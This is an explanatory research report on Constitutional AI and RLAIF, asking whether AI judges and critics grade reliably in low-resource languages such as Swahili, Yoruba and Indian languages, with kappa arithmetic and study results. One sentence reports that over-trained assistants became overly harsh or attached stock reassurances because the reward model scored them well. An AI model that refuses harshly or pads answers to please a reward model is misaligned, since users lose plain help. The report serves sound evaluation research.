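# Reliability of AI critics and judges outside English in constitutional self-critique and RLAIF

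## How written principles become training data, and where language enters

Constitutional AI trains a language model on judgments made by a language model instead of by people. Developers write a list of principles, called the constitution. A model applies these principles, either to criticise and rewrite an answer or to pick the better of two answers, and the results become training data. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and used it to make an assistant less harmful. If a model judges Swahili text less well than English, the method could give Swahili speakers a worse assistant than English speakers get.

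The method grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) breaks RLHF into four steps. First, people rank a model's outputs. Developers then combine the rankings where several people have judged the same output. Next, they use the rankings to fit a reward model, which can score any output. Finally, they adjust the original model to produce high-scoring outputs more often. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model does the ranking. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) classes Constitutional AI as a structured variant of RLAIF because explicit principles guide the model's choices.

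A judge is a language model that scores answers or chooses between them, and a critic is one that describes what is wrong with an answer. Either one is also a feedback model when developers use its output as training data.

### The supervised phase

Bai and colleagues started from a model they had trained only to be helpful, so it tended to comply with harmful requests. An invented request in Swahili illustrates the kind of prompt they gave it: *Nifundishe jinsi ya kuingia kwenye akaunti ya M-Pesa ya jirani yangu bila yeye kujua*, "Teach me how to get into my neighbour's M-Pesa account without them knowing". M-Pesa is a mobile-money service in Kenya, Tanzania and other countries. In this example, the model complies by explaining in Swahili how to trick the neighbour into giving away their PIN.

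The training program now draws one of 16 principles at random. Each principle consists of a critique request and a revision request. The program appends the critique request, which might be to identify ways the model's last response was harmful, unethical or illegal. The model writes in its critique that the answer helps someone steal from a neighbour. The program then appends the revision request, and the model rewrites its answer. The new version begins *Siwezi kukusaidia kwa hilo*, "I can't help you with that", and explains that taking money from another person's account is theft.

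The revised answer replaces the first one, so the cycle can run again under another principle. Bai and colleagues ran it four times on each of 182,831 prompts, for about 731,000 revisions. Crowdworkers wrote 42,496 of the prompts, and a model generated the rest. The model sometimes wrote a revision when asked for a critique, so the researchers put worked examples of critiques and revisions before each request.

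They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the prompts paired with the revisions from all four rounds. To keep the model useful, they mixed in ordinary helpful answers, two for each of 135,296 harmless prompts. The critiques are not in this training set, so a poor critique does damage only through the revision that follows it. Bai and colleagues found that revisions usually became less harmful even when the critique was inaccurate. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* writes the condition for success as *R*(revision) > *R*(original), where *R* measures how well an answer fits the principles.

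### The reinforcement phase

The fine-tuned model next writes two answers to each prompt. Suppose answer A to the M-Pesa request is a one-line refusal, while answer B is a refusal with a reason and a note that a user in a money dispute with the neighbour can go to the police or the company. The feedback model receives a single text containing the conversation, one principle from a second set of 16, the two answers labelled (A) and (B), and the words "The answer is:". Under one of these principles, the model should choose the less harmful answer but avoid one that is too preachy.

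In the basic version the feedback model does not write out a verdict. The program reads off how probable the model finds each letter as the next word and rescales the two probabilities so that they add up to 1:

*p*(B) = P(B) / (P(A) + P(B))

If the model gives the letter A a probability of 0.20 and B 0.60, rescaling them to sum to 1 gives 0.25 and 0.75. This pair is the soft preference label. Bai and colleagues also tried hard labels, which record only the winner as 1 and the loser as 0, and got much worse results. They suspected the soft labels worked because they were well calibrated, meaning the model was right about three times in four when it put 75 percent on an answer. A model that is well calibrated in English may not be well calibrated in Swahili.

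In a variant, the feedback model reasons step by step before it chooses. This reasoning usually leads to a clear choice, so the model's probabilities end up close to 0 or 100 percent. The researchers therefore limited them to between 40 and 60 percent, which stopped the trained model from drifting towards extreme responses.

The labels then go into a reward model. It reads a prompt and an answer and returns a number, *r*. The standard recipe treats the difference between two such numbers as a prediction of which answer wins:

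P(B beats A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(B) − *r*(A)))

Training adjusts the reward model until these predictions are as close as possible to the labels. For a single comparison, the best fit is *r*(B) − *r*(A) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the label for B. A label of 0.75 gives a gap of about 1.10 in favour of B. If the feedback model had been less certain in its reading of the Swahili and returned 0.55, the gap would shrink to 0.20. If it had returned 0.40, the reward model would learn to score the curt refusal higher by 0.41. The reward model fits all the labels at once, so no single label decides a score, and experiments are needed to find how many wrong labels it takes to change the final model.

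Bai and colleagues trained their reward model on 182,831 comparisons that the feedback model had labelled for harmlessness and 135,296 that people had labelled for helpfulness. The method therefore removed only the human labels for harm. In the last step, the assistant (called the "policy" in reinforcement learning) writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This step used all the earlier prompts and 965,442 more generated by a model. The reward model therefore scored many answers that neither people nor the feedback model had compared. If few of its training comparisons were in Swahili, its scores for Swahili answers would depend largely on what it had learned from other languages.

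Some developers skip the reward model. Direct preference optimization, which Coyne describes as increasingly popular, trains the assistant on the preference data directly.

Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers chat with pairs of models, and the crowdworkers found the models trained on AI feedback less harmful than those trained on human labels for harm. But when training ran too long, the assistant became overly harsh or added the same stock reassurance to most of its answers to hostile prompts. It learned to produce such phrases because the reward model had scored them well.

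### Where the language of the text matters

Bai and colleagues published their principles and worked examples in English and did not state the language of their prompts. Nothing in the procedure requires English, but language can affect it at six points.

- The prompt. A request in Swahili gets into the training data only if someone writes it, generates it with a model or translates it. A set of translated English prompts may contain no M-Pesa fraud at all.
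- The answers. A model that writes weak Swahili will offer the judge two clumsy answers, and the judge has to tell bad grammar from bad advice.
- The principle, which can stay in English while the answers are in Swahili, or can itself go through translation. "Preachy" and "age-appropriate" are hard words to carry over. The content may not travel either: one of the 2022 principles asks for the answer closest to what a wise person "like Martin Luther King Jr. or Mahatma Gandhi" might say. Bai and colleagues themselves thought that developers should adapt the principles to the place where people will use the model.
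- The worked examples in front of the request. Those of 2022 are in English and sometimes plainly American. In one of them a user complains about paying taxes for Medicare and Medicaid.
- The critique. The critic must understand the Swahili answer well enough to find the fault in it, and the model must then act on the critique, whichever language it is in.
- The translation step, if there is one. Some systems use pivot judging: they translate the text into English and judge the translation. The Swahili pronoun *yeye* in the M-Pesa request means both "he" and "she". A translator that picks one adds a detail that the user never gave, and one of the 2022 principles tells the critic to look for gender bias.

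The alternative to pivot judging is native-language judging, in which the text, instructions and principles are all in Swahili. Many setups fall between the two, such as judging Swahili answers against an English principle with English examples. Experiments with different setups measure different things, even when their results are all labelled "performance in Swahili".

### Principle-based feedback in 2025 and 2026

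Anthropic still trains its models with a constitution, but it is no longer a list of one- to three-sentence instructions. When Anthropic published a new constitution in January 2026, it wrote that it uses the document at various stages of training. Claude uses it to produce synthetic training data, including answers in line with the document's values and rankings of possible answers. These rankings serve the same purpose as the A-or-B labels did in 2022. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, reported that the text is over 35,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, so a model that applies it has far more to interpret than a single question about which answer is less harmful.

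Anthropic says little about languages in its descriptions of how Claude Opus 5 was trained. The *System Card* (2026) gives the values in the constitution as the aim of post-training. It also notes that Claude usually replies in the user's language and that "output quality varies by language", but it does not say in which languages a model gave feedback. The *Training Data Summary* (2026) lists "prose in a variety of languages" among the types of text. It also lists preference data for reinforcement learning, but does not break that data down by language. These descriptions therefore don't show whether Claude ranked answers in Swahili, ranked only English answers, or worked from translations.

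Others have applied the idea differently. According to *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), the Swiss AI Initiative aligned its model Apertus with principles it derived from Swiss constitutional values. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) splits Claude's constitution into separate criteria, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback. A grader scores each criterion separately, and the reward is a weighted sum of the scores, with initial weights set by AI feedback. A judge in this system could be reliable on one criterion in a given language but not on another, since local manners affect what counts as harsh, for instance, but not what counts as a factual error.

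### Which languages count as low-resource

A low-resource language is one with little text and little labelled data for training. *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) provides the most common way to classify languages by resources. It sorts about 2,500 languages into six classes, using the number of Wikipedia pages to measure unlabelled text and the number of datasets in two large catalogues to measure labelled data.

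| Class | Data available | Examples | Share of languages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | virtually none | Dahalo, Warlpiri | 88.17% | 1.0 billion |
| 1 | some text, almost no labelled data | Cherokee, Bhojpuri | 8.93% | 1.0 billion |
| 2 | a small set of labelled data | Swahili, Zulu, Lao | 0.76% | 300 million |
| 3 | much text, too little labelled data | Indonesian, Bengali, Hebrew | 1.13% | 1.1 billion |
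| 4 | very much text, less labelled data than class 5 | Russian, Korean, Vietnamese | 0.72% | 1.6 billion |
| 5 | plenty of both | English, Spanish, Japanese | 0.28% | 2.5 billion |

A language's number of speakers is a poor predictor of its class. Joshi and colleagues compare two official languages, one with about 29 million native speakers and 2 million Wikipedia articles, and the other with about 18 million native speakers and 5,500 articles.

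*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of 33 papers that use language models as judges, counts classes 0 to 3 as low-resource. According to the table, these classes cover 99 percent of the languages and about 3.4 billion speakers. The survey acknowledges that the classes are older than today's large language models and may misplace some languages. It therefore adds a stricter count without class 3, since current models already support languages such as Indonesian and Thai to a substantial degree. The choice of definition matters for any claim about "low-resource" results, since 19 of the 33 papers cover at least one such language under the wider definition and 13 do under the stricter one. Swahili counts as low-resource under both definitions, while Bengali does so only under the wider one.

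### The worry in four premises

The fear that AI feedback shortchanges speakers of these languages is a chain of claims, and evidence for one link does not settle the next. A judge might be poor at grading Swahili summaries and still recognise a Swahili scam. A developer that collects all its feedback on English text never uses a judge's Swahili verdicts, good or bad, and its Swahili users depend on how well the training carries over. The premises are these:

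1. Judges are less reliable in low-resource languages than in English. They agree less with people who read the language natively, or they change their verdict when the same content appears in another language.
2. The weakness persists when judges apply written principles and when critics write critiques, which are the tasks that Constitutional AI sets them.
3. Training carries the errors of the feedback into the model instead of averaging them out.
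4. People who use the model in those languages therefore get a worse-aligned assistant, one that departs further from the principles its developers wrote.

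## Consistency across languages and how it is measured

A judge is consistent across languages if it gives the same verdict on the same content in each language. Suppose a judge accepts an answer in English and rejects a faithful Swahili translation of it. If the answer is simply right or wrong, a researcher can conclude that one of the verdicts is mistaken without knowing which. This makes consistency inexpensive to test, since researchers need parallel texts (the same items in several languages) but no native readers.

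Inconsistency also implies a minimum error rate. If a judge's English and Swahili verdicts differ on 20 percent of items, its error rates in the two languages must add up to at least 20 percent. A consistent judge can still have a high error rate, because it can make the same mistakes in every language. A judge would be perfectly consistent if it accepted a false claim about vaccines in 25 languages, or if it accepted everything.

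A judge's verdicts should sometimes differ between languages. Advice to leave a 20 percent tip is good in the United States but bad in Japan, so a judge might rightly accept it in English and reject it in Japanese. Researchers mostly avoid this problem by testing judges on mathematics, reading comprehension or exam questions, where the right answer seldom depends on the country.

### Raw agreement and kappa

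The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of language pairs in which an item gets the same verdict. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026) calls this share, averaged over items, "soft consistency", and the share of items on which all languages agree "hard consistency". Hard consistency is much stricter. A judge that errs on 3 percent of items, independently in each of 11 languages, would give the same verdict in about 94 percent of language pairs but would be unanimous across all 11 on only about 72 percent of items.

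Raw agreement flatters a judge that has one habitual answer, since a model that always picks the same option scores 100 percent. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) warns of the same problem in safety judgments, where raw agreement can greatly overstate consistency if one verdict dominates. Kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

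Expected agreement is how often two verdicts would match if the judge handed out its usual mix of verdicts at random. Cohen's kappa compares two raters, and Fleiss' kappa handles more than two. In tests of cross-lingual consistency each language counts as a rater, so a judge's German verdicts are one rater and its Thai verdicts another. For accept-or-reject verdicts the calculation runs as follows:

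1. For each answer, find the share of language pairs with the same verdict. If the judge accepts an answer in four languages and rejects it in a fifth, 6 of the 10 pairs agree, which gives 0.6.
2. Average these shares over all answers. This is the observed agreement.
3. Let *p* be the share of all verdicts that are acceptances. The expected agreement is *p*² + (1 − *p*)².
4. Put both numbers into the formula. The result is 1 if the verdicts always match and 0 if they match no more often than chance.

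Judges sometimes reply without giving a verdict. Dropping those replies makes a judge look more consistent than it is, so *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies* proposes a version of Fleiss' kappa that includes them.

### Five judges, five tasks, 25 languages

Fu and Liu (2025) tested five judges in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.3, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, and Aya Expanse, which Cohere trained specially for many languages. They used five tasks that together cover 25 languages. Each judge read each item in one language at a time, with English instructions that named the language. It wrote a one- or two-sentence justification, then marked the answer correct or incorrect. In a second run, it graded the answer from 1 to 5 instead.

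Every answer was the benchmark's own human-written reference answer. A perfect judge would therefore have accepted all of them.

| Task | Items per language | Answers accepted, by judge | Fleiss' kappa, by judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage (XQuAD) | 1,191 | 79–98% | 0.07–0.37 |
| School mathematics (MGSM) | 250 | 56–85% | 0.10–0.26 |
| Translation (WMT23) | 196 | 54–94% | 0.08–0.17 |
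| Next line of a dialogue (XDailyDialog) | 996 | 75–87% | 0.21–0.38 |
| Summaries (WikiLingua) | 142 | 56–90% | 0.17–0.54 |

Fu and Liu give the average kappa as approximately 0.3, a figure kept in their published abstract, but the values in their preprint average less. The 25 yes/no kappas average about 0.24, and the 25 kappas for grades average about 0.17. Only GPT-4o's yes/no verdicts average above 0.3, at 0.34. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* repeats the 0.3 figure.

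Grades were less consistent than yes/no verdicts in most cases. Fu and Liu suggest that a judge with more options has more ways to be inconsistent. Standard Fleiss' kappa may add to the gap, because it treats a 4 and a 5 as disagreeing just as much as a 1 and a 5.

The translation task has the lowest kappas for most of the judges, but its content differed slightly between languages. The judge checked a Czech translation of an English sentence in one case and a Hebrew translation in another. If the Hebrew translation was worse, the judge would have been right to give a different verdict.

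Fu and Liu then used Cohen's kappa to compare GPT-4o's, Qwen's and Aya's verdicts in each language with their verdicts in English. Agreement was highest for European languages, with kappas between 0.30 and 0.61 for Spanish and German on XQuAD. Fu and Liu suggest that this is because these languages have more training text and are related to English. Agreement was weakest in what they call low-resource languages. They report a kappa of 0.002 for Telugu on the mathematics task, but attribute that figure to Llama 3.3, which is not among the three judges in this comparison.

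This evidence about low-resource languages is weaker than it looks. Fu and Liu count Arabic as low-resource, while other researchers place it in the highest-resource group. Swahili, Bengali and Telugu appear only in the mathematics task, where consistency was poor overall, with kappas around 0.2. A judge that cannot solve the problems may be inconsistent in any language. Fu and Liu suspect this is true of Aya, which did especially badly on mathematics and was not trained mainly for it.

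Neither larger model size nor multilingual training reliably improved consistency across languages. Fu and Liu tested Qwen 2.5 models from 7 to 72 billion parameters and found no trend with size. On translation, the 14-billion model was more consistent than the largest. The larger Aya model was more consistent than the smaller one, but only slightly on translation. Despite its multilingual training, Aya was not clearly more consistent than the general-purpose models.

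The wording of the prompt affected consistency somewhat. When GPT-4o had to explain its grades, its kappa on XQuAD rose from 0.25 to 0.32. Replacing a general grading scale with detailed rules for each grade lowered it again, to 0.22, which is weak evidence that longer written principles may not make a judge more consistent. Letting three of the judges vote was usually more consistent than using the worst of the three alone.

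### How a kappa of 0.3 can hide 96 percent agreement

Aya accepted 96.86 percent of the XQuAD answers, and its verdicts had a kappa of 0.30 across languages. At that acceptance rate, random verdicts in two languages would agree on 0.9686² + 0.0314² = 93.9 percent of answers, which leaves 6.1 points of possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 0.30 means that Aya's agreement exceeded chance by 30 percent of those points, or 1.8 points, so its verdicts in two languages matched about 95.7 percent of the time.

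GPT-4o accepted 65.57 percent of the WikiLingua summaries, so the agreement expected by chance was only 54.8 percent. Its kappa of 0.54, the highest in the study, implies that its verdicts in two languages matched about 79.3 percent of the time. It changed its verdict on roughly one summary in five, while Aya did so on about one XQuAD answer in 23.

The same arithmetic gives the implied agreement for other judges:

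| Judge and task | Accepted | Kappa | Expected agreement | Implied agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, XQuAD | 97.7% | 0.14 | 95.4% | 96.1% |
| Aya, XQuAD | 96.9% | 0.30 | 93.9% | 95.7% |
| GPT-4o, mathematics | 85.0% | 0.24 | 74.5% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4o, summaries | 65.6% | 0.54 | 54.8% | 79.3% |
| Llama 3.3, translation | 53.6% | 0.15 | 50.3% | 57.5% |

GPT-4o's verdicts were about as consistent across languages for mathematics as for summaries, yet its kappa for summaries is more than twice as high. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.3 have almost the same kappa, although GPT-3.5 hardly ever changed its verdict between languages and Llama 3.3 was little more consistent than random verdicts would be. Fu and Liu's conclusion that judges are inconsistent holds for some of these cases, but the average kappa of 0.3 can't show which ones.

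On a test made only of correct answers, every rejection is a mistake, so kappa measures whether the judge makes the *same* mistakes in each language. When Aya wrongly rejected an XQuAD answer in one language, the chance that it also rejected that answer in another was about 32 percent. For GPT-4o on summaries, the chance was about 70 percent. A judge could reach a kappa of 1 only by making identical mistakes in every language, and kappa is undefined for a judge that makes no mistakes, because the formula gives 0 divided by 0.

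Kappa can even be higher where raw agreement is lower. *M-GATE* (2026), a translation benchmark, compares several judges within one language using Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance agreement. The judges gave identical scores 77 percent of the time in German and 68 percent of the time in Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan, but alpha was 0.67 for German and 0.90 for Dzongkha. This is probably because the Dzongkha scores were more spread out, which makes agreement by chance rarer. Kappa and alpha are hard to interpret without knowing how often the judges gave each verdict.

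Raw agreement does not fix the flaw in this design, however. Aya's agreement on XQuAD is very high, but a program that always answered "correct" would score even higher. Fu and Liu showed the judges no wrong answers, so we cannot tell from their results whether a judge would accept one. They acknowledge this gap and explain that parallel wrong answers are hard to obtain.

### Tests that include wrong answers

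In *When Languages Disagree*, Fu and Lu (2026) filled the gap with multiple-choice benchmarks, which come with wrong options already translated. They paired each question with either a right or a wrong answer, chosen with equal probability. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 judged 82.8 percent of items correctly on XCOPA, a test of cause and effect, and 94.6 percent on XStoryCloze, a test of story endings. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 85.5 percent on XCOPA and 92.5 percent on XStoryCloze. The reported kappas were again low, from 0.18 to 0.44.

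Those kappas are too low to measure agreement between the accept-or-reject verdicts. If a judge is wrong 5.4 percent of the time, its verdicts in two languages can differ at most 10.8 percent of the time. With verdicts split about evenly, kappa would be at least 0.78, but Fu and Lu report 0.29 for GPT-4.1 on story endings. Perhaps they calculated kappa on whether each verdict was right or wrong. Nearly all the marks would then be "right", as in the earlier study, and a kappa of 0.29 would correspond to about 93 percent agreement.

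Liu, Fan and Fu (2026) ran a larger test of more recent judges in *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?*, using 311 exam questions in 23 languages from the multilingual benchmark Global-MMLU-Lite. They showed each judge every question once with the right answer and once with a wrong one, which was the same in every language. The judges were OpenAI's GPT-6.1, the smaller Qwen3.8-27B, and Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI that returns a probability for each possible verdict instead of writing text.

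The table gives their results, with balanced accuracy for three of the languages. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, so guessing scores 50 percent.

| Judge | Agreement with English | Fleiss' kappa | English accuracy | Swahili accuracy | Yoruba accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 97.8% | 0.95 | 97.3% | 95.2% | 93.1% |
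| Jev | 93.4% | 0.81 | 93.6% | 83.1% | 74.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7% | 0.63 | 89.9% | 76.2% | 68.8% |

Half the answers on this test are right and half are wrong, so an accurate judge splits its verdicts about evenly, and high raw agreement comes with a high kappa. Jev had 93.4 percent agreement and a kappa of 0.81, while Aya had slightly higher agreement on the earlier test but a kappa of 0.30.

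Liu and colleagues also examined the errors behind the changed verdicts. In seven low-resource languages (Albanian, Burmese, Odia, Swahili, Tajik, Welsh and Yoruba), 10.5 percent of Jev's verdicts were right in English and wrong in the other language, while only 1.4 percent changed the other way. If Jev were equally accurate in English and these languages, and the changes were random, the two figures would be about the same.

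In most of its new errors, Jev accepted a wrong answer that it had rejected in English. These errors made up 8.25 percent of its verdicts in the low-resource languages and about 2 percent in the others. For GPT-6.1, the low-resource figure was 1.03 percent. A test made only of correct answers would have missed Jev's main fault. In its new errors, Qwen mostly rejected correct answers. So although both models are "less consistent in low-resource languages", they would spoil training data in different ways.

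Consistency with English also varies a good deal among low-resource languages. Jev's verdicts matched its English ones 96.8 percent of the time in Albanian but only 77.5 percent in Yoruba. Liu and colleagues took the resource groups from the benchmark, which classes Arabic as high-resource.

Some of the gap between the judges may come from their settings, since Liu and colleagues turned off Qwen's step-by-step reasoning but let GPT-6.1 reason a little before it answered. Exam questions are also a narrow test of a judge. A model that knows the fact and understands the question will usually get the verdict right, but there is no answer key for whether a response is "less harmful" or "too preachy".

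### Rankings in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian

Chung and Freienthal (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation*, tested judgments closer to these. They had six language models write customer-support dialogues in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian, related languages with rich systems of word endings. They drew the settings for the dialogues, such as the industry, the customer's problem, the agent's experience and the number of messages, from the same lists in each language. GPT-5-mini then scored 100 dialogues per model and language for grammar, readability, fluency and coherence. In a separate task, it guessed the settings from the dialogue to check whether the writing model had followed its instructions.

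If each of the six models is equally good in all three languages, a consistent judge should rank them in the same order in each language. Chung and Freienthal measured this with Kendall's tau. Six models make 15 pairs, and tau is the number of pairs ranked in the same order in two languages minus the number ranked in reversed order, divided by 15 (with an adjustment for ties). Tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

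| Judged quality | Estonian–Finnish | Estonian–Hungarian | Finnish–Hungarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readability | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Grammar | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Fluency | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Coherence | −0.38 | −0.14 | 0.28 |
| Recovery of the settings | −0.15 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

Chung and Freienthal conclude that judges can compare surface qualities across these languages, but that their judgments of coherence do not transfer from one language to another. The conclusion about surface qualities is well supported. For example, the judges' average grammar scores rank the six models in the same order in all three languages.

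The finding on coherence is much less certain. For Finnish and Hungarian, the main text gives a tau of −0.17, but the appendix gives 0.28 and shows no pair of models in reversed order. The 95 percent interval for Estonian and Finnish runs from −0.65 to 0.65. The published averages also contradict the finding. In all three languages, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 have the highest coherence averages, followed by Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral, and Command-R and Llama 3.1 8B have the lowest. Ranking the models by these averages gives a tau of 0.83 to 0.87. The top two are never more than 0.02 apart on a scale of 0 to 3, so their order means little.

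The rankings for recovery of the settings really are unstable, since the averages also give a tau of only 0.14 to 0.20. But the judge struggled with this task in English too. When Chung and Freienthal tried six judges on the Finnish dialogues, each picked the right industry from a list of more than 40 only about one time in ten. They attribute the instability more to the task than to the language.

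All these comparisons are also limited because the models wrote new dialogues in each language instead of translating the same ones, so the judge never scored the same content in two languages. For example, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 2.34 for coherence in Estonian and 2.62 in Finnish. The judge may be harsher in Estonian, or the model may write worse Estonian. Chung and Freienthal argue that the stable surface scores make worse writing a less likely explanation, but they concede that they cannot rule it out.

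A stable ranking across languages does not guarantee that scores mean the same thing in each one. In *Language-Dependent Miscalibration in Multilingual LLM Evaluators*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues found large shifts in judges' scores between languages, which checks of pairwise accuracy can miss. If a developer keeps every answer that scores above a fixed threshold, these shifts change how many answers are kept in each language. They matter less when the judge only chooses between two answers to the same Swahili prompt.

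### How far this supports premise 1

The evidence for premise 1 is strong for weaker judges on questions with one right answer. Jev and Qwen were 10 to 21 points less accurate in Swahili or Yoruba than in English. The gap is much smaller for the strongest judge, GPT-6.1. It was wrong on 2.7 percent of the English items and 6.9 percent of the Yoruba ones, about two and a half times the English rate.

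A developer's choice of judge determines which of these results applies to it, and cost is not always a reason to choose a weak one. At the prices Liu and colleagues recorded, it would cost about $150 to use GPT-6.1 to judge as many short exam answers as Bai and colleagues had harmlessness comparisons. Longer texts and principles would cost more, and a developer that collects new verdicts throughout training would need far more of them.

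The evidence for and against consistency across languages is weak for open-ended qualities. The Finno-Ugric study does not establish that judgments of coherence fail to carry over between languages. Hungarian is also a poor test case for languages with little data, since Liu and colleagues place it in the middle group. None of these studies tested consistency in a language with virtually no data, such as Dahalo or Warlpiri.

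## Agreement with native readers

An AI judge can be consistent across languages and still be wrong in all of them, so researchers also compare its verdicts with those of native readers. They measure human agreement as the share of verdicts that match, or as a kappa based on that share. This is a stronger test than consistency because it compares the judge with an outside standard, and it also works for questions that have no answer key. It is expensive, however, because researchers must find, train and pay several readers for each language.

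### Why the readers' own disagreement matters

Native readers disagree with one another too, which limits how well even a good judge can score. Suppose three readers mark answers as harmful or harmless, and researchers treat the majority verdict as correct. The judge is right about 80 percent of the answers in both English and Swahili. Each English reader is right about 90 percent of them. The Swahili readers had less training for the task, so each is right about only 70 percent. If everyone's mistakes are independent, the figures come out as follows:

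| | English | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Judge is right | 80% | 80% |
| Each reader is right | 90% | 70% |
| Two readers agree with each other | 82% | 58% |
| Majority of three readers is right | 97% | 78% |
| Judge agrees with the majority | 78% | 67% |

The judge's agreement with native readers is 11 points lower in Swahili than in English, although it judges both languages equally well. The last row alone would wrongly suggest that the judge is worse in Swahili. The low agreement between the Swahili readers themselves is a sign that the judge may not be the cause, so a judge's agreement figure means little without the readers' own.

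A judge can agree with readers more often than they agree with each other, although researchers often treat the readers' agreement as a ceiling. If each English reader is right 90 percent of the time and two readers match 82 percent of the time, a judge that never made a mistake would match a single reader 90 percent of the time. Comparing the judge with a majority verdict raises its agreement further, because the majority is right more often than any one reader. A judge exactly as good as one English reader would match the majority on 88 percent of answers. A judge that matched the majority on only 82 percent would be worse than a reader, even though two readers also match 82 percent of the time.

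Native readers can disagree on some questions without any of them being wrong. Two Swahili speakers may reasonably differ on whether a refusal is too preachy, and a majority verdict hides their disagreement.

### Ten Indian languages

*PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) measured both kinds of agreement in ten Indian languages. Native speakers wrote 20 questions in each language: five on health, five on finance and ten on local culture. One of the cultural questions asks why film actors rise in politics in the states around Karnataka but not in Karnataka itself. Between 12 and 20 language models answered the questions in each language.

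Three native readers and a judge, OpenAI's GPT-4-32K, then chose the better of two answers, or called a tie, in 21,690 comparisons. They also made 8,640 ratings of single answers, covering language quality, how well the answer did what the question asked, and whether it contained invented facts. The table gives the average kappas.

| Task | Questions | Readers with each other | Judge with readers |
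|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing two answers | all | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| | health and finance | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| | cultural | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Rating one answer | all | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| | health and finance | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| | cultural | 0.47 | 0.24 |

In comparisons, the judge agreed with the readers almost as closely as they agreed with each other, though measuring it against their combined verdict gave it an advantage. It fell well short in ratings, where its kappa was 0.18 lower than for comparisons. The readers' kappa was only 0.05 lower, although they also found rating harder, partly because they had to search online to check for invented facts. The judge overlooked invented facts and grammatical mistakes, and it tended to give higher scores than people did.

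The judge's agreement with the readers also fell from 0.37 on health and finance questions to 0.24 on cultural ones, while the readers' agreement with each other fell only slightly. Watts and colleagues conclude that the judge did not know enough about the local cultures. A developer could run into the same problem with a principle against offending people, since what gives offence depends on local custom.

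The judge's agreement with readers also varied by language. In comparisons, it was very low for Marathi, Bengali and Punjabi, and readers agreed more with each other than with the judge in every language except Hindi and Kannada. In ratings, it was lowest for Bengali and Odia. Readers agreed with each other on ratings about equally well in all ten languages, so disagreement among them can't explain those two low results.

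Watts and colleagues also ranked the models by the readers' verdicts and by the judge's, and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau.

| Language | Tau, from comparisons | Tau, from ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| Punjabi | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Telugu | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| Tamil | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Kannada | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Odia | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| Hindi | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Malayalam | 0.82 | 0.66 |
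| Marathi | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Gujarati | 0.85 | 0.75 |

Marathi has one of the highest tau values, although the judge agreed poorly with readers on individual Marathi comparisons. A model's place in the ranking depends on more than 200 comparisons, so many of the judge's mistakes cancel out. A judge can therefore be good enough to rank models in a language and still produce poor preference labels, because each label records a single comparison.

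The amount of text in a language does not predict these results well. Bengali, in class 3 of Joshi and colleagues' scheme, has the lowest tau in both columns, while Gujarati, with much less text, has the highest for comparisons. With only 20 questions per language, some of the differences may be chance. Watts and colleagues also did not include English, so their results show how far the judge falls short of native readers, but not whether it would have done better in English.

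### Seven languages with one set of scores

In *Exploring the Multilingual NLG Evaluation Abilities of LLM-Based Evaluators*, Chang, Gao and colleagues (2025) had ten judges score 500 answers in each of seven languages, including English, on a scale of 1 to 5. They compared these scores with reference scores from the existing RECON dataset using Pearson's correlation, which is 1 if the two sets of scores rise and fall exactly in line and 0 if they have no linear relation. The table shows six of the judges.

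| Judge | English | German | Hindi | Urdu | Bengali | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.32 |

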